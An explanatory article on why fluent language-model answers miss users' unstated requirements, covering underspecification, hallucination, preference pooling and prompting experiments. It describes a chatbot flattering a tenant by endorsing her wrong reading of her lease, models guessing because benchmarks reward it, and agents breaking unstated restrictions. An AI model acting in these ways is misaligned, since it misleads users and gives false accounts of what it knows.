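# Customizing large language model outputs to a user's requirements, and why plausible answers can miss them

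## How a general model is adapted and how its answers can miss

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies build the models to be general, so the same one can draft a wedding speech for one person and repair a spreadsheet formula for another. Customizing a model's output means getting it to produce the answer a particular person needs for a particular purpose.

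Language models now reply fluently to almost any request, but fluency is a poor guide to whether a reply is useful. A *plausible answer* reads as fluent and competent, whether or not it serves the user. A *wanted answer* is the one the user would choose if they could check it fully against their purpose. A *requirement* is anything an answer must satisfy to serve the user, including things the user never mentioned. A plausible answer differs from the wanted one in the requirements it fails to meet.

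### From predicting text to answering requests

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary*, a reference page for developers who use the company's Claude models, puts a token at about 3.5 characters of English, so a 150-word summary comes to roughly 250 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

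P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

That product has no term for truth or for the reader's purpose. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) compares language models to "improv machines" that are good at replicating patterns but have no built-in check on whether the result is correct or useful. Developers have since attached search engines and other tools that provide some external checking, but the models still generate text token by token.

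Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. The resulting *base model* continues text, so it may continue a request without fulfilling it.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of a successor to GPT-3, gives a well-known example. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web page. On a page of classroom exercises, the likeliest next line may well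 be another exercise, so the output was a reasonable prediction even though it was useless as an answer.

The successor, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations and rankings, produced a sentence about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back for everyone to see. A child could follow it, but OpenAI had asked for a few sentences, so even this showcase answer missed a small stated requirement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, opens by stating that bigger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. Today's chatbots have all had further training of this general kind. They no longer usually fail by echoing requests, and their remaining failures look much more like answers.

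### Where to intervene, and who can

The *prompt* is the text a model receives when it is used, including any examples and documents. The user's message usually follows a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions typically written by a developer. Mistral AI, a French model maker, says a system prompt contains information such as persona, output format and constraints, and that end users do not see it. Rewording the prompt or adding documents to it is the easiest way to change an answer.

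Decoding, the step in which software picks each token from the model's probabilities, is also adjustable. Its best-known setting, *temperature*, sharpens or flattens those probabilities. If one token is twice as probable as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as probable, and a temperature of 2 makes it only about 1.4 times as probable.

*Fine-tuning* changes a model's weights through further training for a narrower purpose. One form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards outputs that people prefer.

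Finally, conversation can help fit answers to the user. The user can answer the model's clarifying questions or correct a first draft, and a product can reuse facts about the user from earlier sessions.

Three parties can adapt a model, each to a different extent. The model's maker can change everything. An application developer, such as an airline building a customer-service assistant, writes the system prompt and often chooses the decoding settings. The end user mostly works through the conversation and any preferences the product lets them save. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a layered system in which developers customize the model within bounds that Anthropic has set, and users adjust it within bounds that developers allow.

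A business's instructions to a model can conflict with what a user wants from it. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that passengers don't mistake a remark about storms for official word on delays. An answer that follows this instruction won't give a passenger who asks about a storm the information she wants. Anthropic wants Claude to follow such an instruction but also to tell the passenger that it can't help with the subject, so that she can look elsewhere.

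Outside developers have fewer ways to change a model's weights than they used to, at least at two of the largest companies. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its standard developer interface. Developers can still download and train an open model, but those who build on closed models work mainly with prompts and conversation.

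### Five fluent answers to one request

To illustrate the possible failures, suppose a tenant has an eleven-page lease on an apartment for twelve months at $1,400 a month. Clause 9 lets her leave early if she gives sixty days' written notice and pays two months' rent, or $2,800. Under clause 12, the lease renews for another year unless she gives notice sixty days before it ends. She pastes the lease into a chatbot and asks for a plain summary in 150 words. She does not mention that her employer may move her to another city in the spring. The answer she wants would give the rent, the term, the renewal deadline and the cost of leaving early, in words she might use herself.

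Suppose the chatbot gets all of that right but adds, "You may keep one cat or small dog for an extra deposit of $300." The lease contains no such clause. This is *hallucination*, fluent content with no basis in the source or in fact. Many leases have pet clauses, so such a sentence is likely in a lease summary, and she can catch the error only by reading the eleven pages she wanted summarized.

A different answer begins, "A lease is a binding contract between a landlord and a tenant," then explains how the law usually treats deposits, repairs and notice. Every sentence may be true, and the answer would suit someone revising for a housing law exam, but the tenant learns nothing about her own lease.

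The summary can also run to exactly 150 words without stating any of the lease's terms: "This lease sets out the key terms of your tenancy, including your rent, your deposit and the responsibilities of both parties," and so on. Meeting stated conditions such as a length or a format is *constraint satisfaction*, whereas *response quality* is how well an answer does the user's task. This summary meets the length constraint perfectly, but its response quality is close to nil.

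Suppose a tenant asks for a plain-language summary of her lease and the model writes, "Lessee may terminate early under cl. 9 upon sixty days' written notice and payment of liquidated damages equal to two months' rent." This is accurate and complete, and it would suit a paralegal, but the tenant may not understand it. What counts as plain depends on the reader, and she gave no clue about how much legal language she can follow.

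In the last case, she adds to her request, "As I read it, I can leave whenever I like with a month's notice." The chatbot congratulates her on a careful reading and describes the lease as flexible, with one month's notice. This is *sycophancy*, which means agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. She would probably like this answer best of the five, but acting on it could cost her $2,800.

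### What the prompt leaves open

Some of these failures begin with a prompt that omits essential requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this *underspecification* and note that it means "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." In their example, a developer's prompt for a travel assistant covers the task, the tone, a ban on handling bookings and the need to clarify ambiguous preferences, but not whether to warn about bad weather or remind travelers about visas. The visa reminder matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the prompt on a few domestic trips would never notice its absence. Yang and colleagues think the problem is worse for developers, whose prompts have to work for people they will never meet, than for ordinary users, who can try again until an answer satisfies them.

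People normally leave things out when they speak, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes from earlier work in linguistics. Listeners fill the gaps from what they know of the speaker, but a model has much less information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rules for model behavior, acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI therefore trains its models towards defaults, which are best guesses that apply until a developer or user states a preference.

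In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith divide what the model has to guess into immediate desires, final goals and background standards. The model should read the immediate desire "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Final goals are the reasons behind the request, and background standards are requirements the user might not list even if asked. In the tenant's case, the immediate desire is a short summary and the final goal is to know whether she can afford to move. A background standard might be that the summary keeps to dollars and dates as the lease gives them. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, they want the model to ask.

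A fuller prompt, in which she mentioned that she had no legal training and might move in April, would rule out the paralegal's version and make the empty one harder to defend. It would help less with the pet clause, because she had already asked for a summary of her lease and included the lease, and nothing in her request supported the answer about a cat. The sycophantic answer also contradicts a clause in the prompt. Better specification helps more with answers that fit the words of a request but miss its purpose than with answers that are false.

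### Grading an answer

To compare many answers, researchers need a way to score them. A common method is a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Here is a small rubric for the lease, applied to the five answers, assuming they all keep to the requested length.

| Answer | About 150 words | No false claim about this lease | Gives notice and fee for leaving early | Free of legal jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
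| Invented pet clause | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lease law in general | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right length, no content | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written for a lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endorses the mistaken reading | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All five answers pass a test that checks only length. On the whole rubric, four of them score 75 percent and the sycophantic one scores 50. The answer with a made-up clause scores the same as the one with legal jargon, although only the made-up clause could lead to a dispute with the landlord over a dog. Giving accuracy more weight would separate them, but someone has to choose the weight. Choosing the criteria also takes judgment. Yang and colleagues gathered candidate requirements from existing prompts and from an LLM's suggestions, then kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important, which left twenty for each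 task.

A short script can count words, but checking the other columns requires reading. Researchers often give that job to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Yang and colleagues used scripts for some requirements and an LLM judge for others. When they checked a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, humans agreed with the judge 95.6 percent of the time on average. That is good agreement on narrow yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't show that a judge could pick the summary this tenant would want, because the text it grades doesn't include her reason for asking.

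### Kinds of evidence

An invented lease is not evidence of how often such failures happen or what reduces them. Formal theory can prove, from stated assumptions, that the most likely or highest-scoring answer need not be the one the user wanted, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in any real product. Controlled experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers change one thing, such as the wording of the prompt, the training data, the user profile or whether the model asks a question first, and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute differences in the answers to that change. They still measure those differences only by the score they chose. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed grading, let researchers compare many models on the same stated requirements, but they omit unwritten ones like the tenant's spring move.

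Finding out whether she would notice the pet clause requires studies of human judgment in which the researchers know which answers are sound and the participants do not. Records of systems in use contain real requests with something at stake, but researchers seldom know what answer the user wanted. They have to rely on signs such as a rephrased question, an abandoned chat or a thumbs-up, which the sycophantic summary might well have received.

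## Theory of why a likely answer may not be the wanted one

### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining scores a model on every token of real text, with a heavier penalty the less probable the model had made that token. Averaged over texts x from the training distribution p, the penalty for a model p̂ is

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)] = E[−log p̂(x₁) − log p̂(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p̂(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

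Engineers call this the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it. Suppose 70 percent of the replies on web pages about when a landlord may keep a deposit repeat a popular mistake, and 30 percent state the law correctly. If each reply is treated as a single unit, a model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.7 and the correct reply 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the mistake 0.1 and the correct reply 0.9 has a loss of 1.64. The more truthful model has the higher loss because the loss compares its output only with what people wrote.

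The argument applies only when the text that usually follows a prompt differs from the answer the user wants, and the two often match. The most likely text after a clear question in a good textbook is a good answer, so a well-chosen prompt can make the most likely answer a useful one. Developers also train chatbots further on other objectives, such as RLHF. The loss above describes where a chatbot's habits started, but not how many of them remain after this training.

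### When a model could have done better

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish that case from one in which the model could have done better. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub, and an appendix gave a testable definition of misalignment. Under that definition, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

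"Capable" has a broad meaning here. A model counts as having an ability if researchers could bring it out with a better prompt, a little fine-tuning or changes to the model's internals. It also counts if the model succeeds at another task that requires the ability. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether a program can have intentions, which Chen and colleagues thought unclear for models of this kind.

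"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" predicts that a model trained to continue text will follow confused code with more confused code, even when it can write clean code. To test this, the researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short programming problems. Typical bugs were a count that ran one step too far or a single mistyped character, so the code often ran but gave a wrong result. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three subtly buggy ones, or no examples. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

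Codex wrote better code after correct examples, so it was capable of doing so, which meets the first condition. The second condition has weaker support, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognize the instruction. They also raised another possible explanation, a robustness failure. If the buggy examples looked unlike anything in the training data, the model might have been unable to write good code after seeing them. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub is full of similar bugs. The gap also grows in larger models, which fits imitation better than a robustness failure but doesn't rule out the latter.

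A later experiment found a much larger drop but tests the definition less cleanly. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the opening lines of a program to finish. One model, CodeGen-2B, passed the tests 54.9 percent of the time after a sound opening. When one operator in the opening was altered, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, it passed only 3.1 percent of the time, which was worse than its 9.3 percent with no opening at all. But a bad opening can make a correct ending difficult or impossible, so some of those failures may not reflect an ability the model had but didn't use. The earlier Codex experiment avoids this problem because its buggy examples were finished functions, and Codex could still write a correct one after them. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, so they illustrate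 a mechanism but are poor evidence about current coding assistants.

In 2021, some AI safety researchers applied the same idea to medicine. They reasoned that GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and that certain prompts suggested it could use what it had learned. It seemed able to give better health advice than strangers on a forum, but it usually didn't, because by default it continued a health question much as a random internet user might.

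One reply was that the problem might be so easy that solving it would teach little, since developers could fine-tune the model on expert advice. Others feared instead that if people who can't judge medical advice supply the feedback, the model will learn to give advice that looks good to them. A third group pointed out that nobody knew where GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make the model apply it, and they doubted that rewarding its outputs was the right place to start. The whole debate relied on impressions of what GPT-3 knew.

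In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured models' knowledge of simpler facts. They asked three models, with seven to nine billion weights each, about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and scored knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. With one correct answer and four wrong ones, ranking the correct answer second gives a score of 0.75.

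Researchers ranked the answers by the probability each model gave them, and then again with a simple classifier that took the model's internal activity as input. The classifier's rankings scored 40 percent higher on average, in relative terms. The gap was 14 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier put the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

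This supports the claim that models can contain more information than they express. However, the model may not be able to use all the information a trained classifier can find in it when it writes. In that case, the model would omit the information because it couldn't retrieve it, not because it was withholding it.

### One prompt, several purposes

Even a model that always used its full ability would need to know what to use it for. Suppose the tenant pastes in her lease and writes only, "Can you help me with this?" She might want a plain summary, a letter giving notice, a check for unusual clauses or a translation for her mother. If the four purposes are equally likely and each needs a different answer, then whatever the model writes will suit only one of them, and it succeeds at most 25 percent of the time. A larger model would do no better, because the missing fact is in her head. More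 generally, for purposes that need different answers,

P(success) ≤ the probability of the likeliest purpose, given everything the model has received

If 70 percent of the people who send a lease with the same message want a summary, a model that always summarizes will succeed 70 percent of the time. If there are instead four equally likely purposes, and the user adds a detail that excludes two of them, the highest success rate a model can expect rises from 25 to 50 percent.

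Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, extend this reasoning to large families of tasks. They treat the prompt as a communication channel with limited capacity. Let K be the number of equally likely tasks, and let B be the most information about the task, in bits, that reaches the part of the system that writes the answer. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

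P(wrong task) ≥ 1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K

With 1,024 possible tasks and three bits of information, the system must mistake the task at least 60 percent of the time. For the lease, with four purposes and no information, the formula gives a minimum of only 50 percent, which is weaker than the 75 percent that counting gives. The formula is more useful when there are too many tasks to list. Mguni and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss by multiplying the formula's minimum error rate by the loss from treating one task as another and by the chance that a user's task belongs to the family.

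Their medical example shows how an honest and careful report can lose information. A patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, though its actual severity can be any value between 0 and 1. Severities of 0.61 and 0.69 both become a 7, so the system can do no better than assume 0.65, and more training data will never remove the remaining error. A proof that some error must remain doesn't show that the error is serious, and in this case it is typically only about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would rarely change a treatment.

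The weakest assumption, which Mguni and colleagues state openly, is that no single answer can serve two tasks well. It is reasonable for tasks as different as a translation and a notice letter. But a chatbot could summarize the lease and add a short draft of the notice letter, satisfying two of the four possible tenants with a somewhat longer answer. It could also ask the tenant what she needs, when a question is worth her time. The theorem allows for this, since her reply raises B. Mguni and colleagues suggest interaction, images and external memory as ways to lower the floor. They add that a longer prompt helps only if the extra words carry information about the task.

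They also prove that an error can remain when the system knows the task perfectly. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of needing urgent care, but a safety policy stops the system from reporting more than 60 percent. The system can't report the right number, however much the doctor clarifies the request. The airline assistant that may not discuss the weather has a similar limit. Whether such a limit is a defect depends on what it prevents, but the theorem covers only how it makes the answer worse for the user.

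### Adding up many people's preferences

Developers can collect information about what people want by showing them pairs of answers and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model, which scores answers during later training, to the choices. The usual method assumes that each answer a has a single score u(a) and that people choose a over b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

People's choices also depend on information the reward model never receives, such as who they are and what they need. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. They proved that when it is present, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

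Suppose users compare a short, a medium and a long summary of a lease. Of these, 51 percent rank the short one first, the medium one second and the long one last. The other 49 percent want detail, so they rank the medium one first, the long one second and the short one last. Each cell below gives the share of users who prefer the row's summary to the column's.

| Answer | Over short | Over medium | Over long | Sum |
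|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (A) | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Medium (B) | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Long (C) | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

Using averages instead of sums doesn't change the order. The medium summary wins easily, although most users want the short one. The result also depends on the long summary, which nobody ranks first. If the developers had left it out, the short summary would have won by 51 to 49.

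Borda counting also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, citing earlier work on voting. If the 51 percent falsely claimed to prefer the long summary to the medium one, the scores would become 1.02 for short, 1.00 for long and 0.98 for medium, and the short summary they wanted would win.

One defense of the method is that the medium summary is nobody's last choice, whereas the short one is the last choice of 49 percent. If everyone has to receive the same answer, the medium one may well be the fairest. But a chatbot can give different people different answers, so everyone in this example could have their first choice if there were a model for each user, or just a line in the prompt about how much detail the user likes.

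Pooling can do more harm when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from the mention and 20 percent gain twenty, the average gain is 3.2 units, yet 80 percent of users still prefer the answer without it. Comparisons record which answer people preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

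They also prove that if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Pooling therefore causes problems when people differ systematically, but not when they make unsystematic mistakes about a quality they all value. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

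Hidden context affects real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts, and a model trained on both sets did so for 25.1 percent. The comparison shows that mixing criteria changes how a reward model ranks replies, but it doesn't separate the effect of Borda counting from the effect of adding data about helpfulness.

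### Why guessing can pay

Models also make mistakes about facts that, unlike the right length for a summary, leave no room for reasonable disagreement, such as a date of birth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an earlier version in *Calibrated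 Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the newer paper extends it to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know."

The result applies to models that are roughly *calibrated*, meaning their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Cross-entropy training pushes base models toward calibration. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replied "I don't know," would never invent a birthday, though it would predict text very poorly.

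Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way people grade models discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented information.

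They propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions of each test and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60 percent sure would lose three points on average by guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading the same guess would earn 0.6.

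The arithmetic is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It can explain what chatbots do only if developers train or select models by scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues infer this from how much the field relies on such benchmarks, but they don't measure how much hallucination the grading causes. A developer who penalized false answers in its own training could weaken the effect, however public tests are scored. Search tools help with facts the model lacks, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still raises the expected score under the same grading.

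Their account also covers only answers that someone can judge wrong from the prompt and the reply. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives a reply about cellphones. Nothing in the reply is false, so it isn't an error by their definition, but the user still lacks the answer they wanted. A confidence target wouldn't help, because the model could assign full confidence to those facts.

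### From possible errors to their size

Each of these arguments depends on quantities that can only be learned by observation. The loss from an ambiguous prompt depends on how many purposes real users have in mind and how unequal the probabilities of those purposes are. The harm from pooling people's preferences depends on how much those preferences differ and how much each person has at stake. The theorems also can't be used to work out how much each cause contributes when several act at once. If a chatbot gives the tenant an invented clause, the cause might be imitation of typical leases, a tendency to guess, or raters' preference for summaries that looked complete.

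## Experiments on prompting

### How a prompt changes an answer

A prompt can change a model's answer without changing its weights, because each new token depends on all the text before it. If the tenant adds "I have no legal training" to her request, words such as "lessee" should become less likely throughout the summary. This effect lasts only while her sentence remains in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning affects every later request.

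Besides instructions, a prompt can contain worked examples, which are sample inputs with finished answers. These often convey the form of an answer more than its substance. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models did nearly as well on several classification tasks when researchers randomized the answers in the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for strong models, examples mainly align the output format and don't improve reasoning. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), examples of long reasoning lowered reasoning models' scores on hard test questions. Substance can still matter, since Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones.

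Documents added to a prompt supply facts that the model lacks or can't recall. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write small programs for a recent type of AMD chip. The programs used an average of 4.25 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity. When a search tool added passages from technical manuals to the prompt, the average rose to 16.33 percent.

### Leaving requirements out

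Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt omits a requirement. They drew up twenty requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. A product description had to avoid Markdown formatting, for example, and travel advice had to warn about weather that might disrupt the planned activities. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. This let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. They tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

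Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percent on average, and by 93.1 percent in the worst case. But in 41.1 percent of cases, models met an omitted requirement more than 98 percent of the time. They did so for 70.7 percent of format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, but for only 22.9 percent of conditional requirements, which apply only to some requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because developers train models to follow the more universal conventions by default, while special cases such as a weather warning are hard to predict.

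Developers tended to specify requirements that models would meet anyway, rather than the ones models were likely to miss. Without being told, models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from existing developer prompts. Only 14.3 percent of the requirements from these prompts were conditional, the kind that models missed most often.

Default behavior can also disappear when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left behavior stable or improved it, but compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of the requirements omitted from the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who never asked for skimmable text, because the model already produced it, would have had no reason to test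 for it.

These percentages depend on which requirements the researchers chose, because models weren't penalized for missing a requirement that nobody thought of. About two thirds of the final list came from GPT-4o, which brainstormed requirements and reviewed other models' mistakes. Only five of the sixty requirements concerned format, so the 70.7 percent figure comes from a small sample, and a list with more format requirements would probably have made the models look better at guessing. Nobody in the experiment had a real trip to plan or product to sell, so the design can show how stating a requirement affects whether a model meets it, but not whether an answer that meets all twenty is what a traveler would want.

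### What users leave out, and how newer models respond

Real conversations give some evidence of what users omit. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of exchanges between three junior researchers and a research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. Of 203 questions that the users reworded after seeing an answer, 176 had information in the final version that was missing from the first. In these cases, the first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 45 percent of the time, a precise technical term 37 percent of the time and a preference about the answer 33 percent of the time. The sample of three people is small, and the method misses any requirement that users never realized they had left out.

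Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. In one, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with the broader term "pain relievers." They gave both versions to three agents, one running GPT-5.4, and had another model grade the reports against the original question. The reports on the vaguer questions met the original need significantly less well. Their citations, where the researchers could check them, supported the text about as often as those in the other reports, so checking the sources would do little to reveal that a report had answered a different question.

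Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran a larger test on agents that carry out computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. They paired each of five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context). For each of 48 tasks, they wrote a complete prompt and versions with something missing or ambiguous. The table gives average results for the complete prompts and those with something missing.

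| Prompt | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually led to visibly unfinished work. When the restrictions were missing, the agents finished as often as before but almost always did something the user would have forbidden. The danger in ordinary use is lower than the zero in the last row suggests, because Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that could break the rules, and an agent can't obey a rule it has no way to infer. Still, a user who checked only whether the job was done would see no difference between the first row and the last.

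Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably expose a gap in the question either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled ten programs for each of a set of coding tasks with incomplete descriptions. On 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, it found no difference in what the ten programs did. The model had used the same reading of the description each time, so comparing the programs didn't show that other readings were possible.

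Models sometimes detect that a prompt is missing information. When *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed what a factual question referred to, models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7 percent of the time. They usually answered anyway, and the share of prompts that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9 to 31.8 percent.

### Stating everything, or choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues found that listing every requirement in a prompt makes models more likely to miss each one. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With nineteen in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim and not using Markdown. Models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. For example, GPT-4o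 became 81.3 percent less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code.

Newer models handle multiple instructions better but still have limits. Vasileva (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that GPT-5.5's chance of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. Following one instruction can also make others impossible to follow. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to write in JSON, a format of labeled fields that programs can read. This made four of the other instructions impossible to follow, and the model gave no warning.

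Extra detail can hurt for other reasons. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) records 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed with a programming prompt but succeeded with a less specific version of it. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) reports that spelling out purpose, audience and tone helped with vague business requests but made answers to clear travel requests worse. Peng's evidence is weak, because Peng works for the company whose platform expands the prompts, and an LLM judge had to guess what the user of each short prompt wanted.

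Yang and colleagues therefore built optimizers that take the requirements into account. One searches for the best choice of which requirements to state in the prompt and which to leave out. Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, too many to test. The program tries a few, measures how many of the twenty requirements the answers meet, including the ones it left out, and uses the results to choose the next combination. For the trip advisor, it could drop "be friendly and casual" if the model is friendly anyway, which leaves fewer instructions to compete with the reminder about visas. A second optimizer keeps a longer list but rewrites it, for example by grouping related requirements.

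The researchers started from prompts with nineteen requirements and used Llama 3.3, the weaker of the two models at following long lists. The rewriting optimizer improved the average score by 5.8 points and the switching optimizer by 3.8. The trip advisor's score improved least, from 80.3 percent to about 81 with either optimizer, although switching cut the prompt from 299 tokens to 170. Product descriptions improved by about eight points or more with both. The final test used new inputs but the same twenty requirements, so it couldn't detect whether dropping instructions had harmed something outside the list.

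### The same purpose in different words

Two people with the same need rarely type the same request. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on what the user wants and how much on the wording. They asked estimation questions with numerical answers on topics such as transport and personal finance. They treated a change to a key quantity, such as the income in a question about tax, as a change in what the user wants. To change only the wording, they translated each question through several languages and back into English, then removed versions whose meaning had shifted.

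The measure splits the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to one: variation due to purpose, variation due to wording, and variation across repeated answers to the same prompt. For example, a model might estimate weekly grocery bills for two or four people. With one wording, its average answers are $100 for two people and $200 for four. With another, they are $120 and $220. Repeated answers to any single prompt have a standard deviation of $20. The change of purpose, here the number of people, contributes a variance of 2,500, the wording 100 and the repetition 400, so the shares are about 83, 3 and 13 percent.

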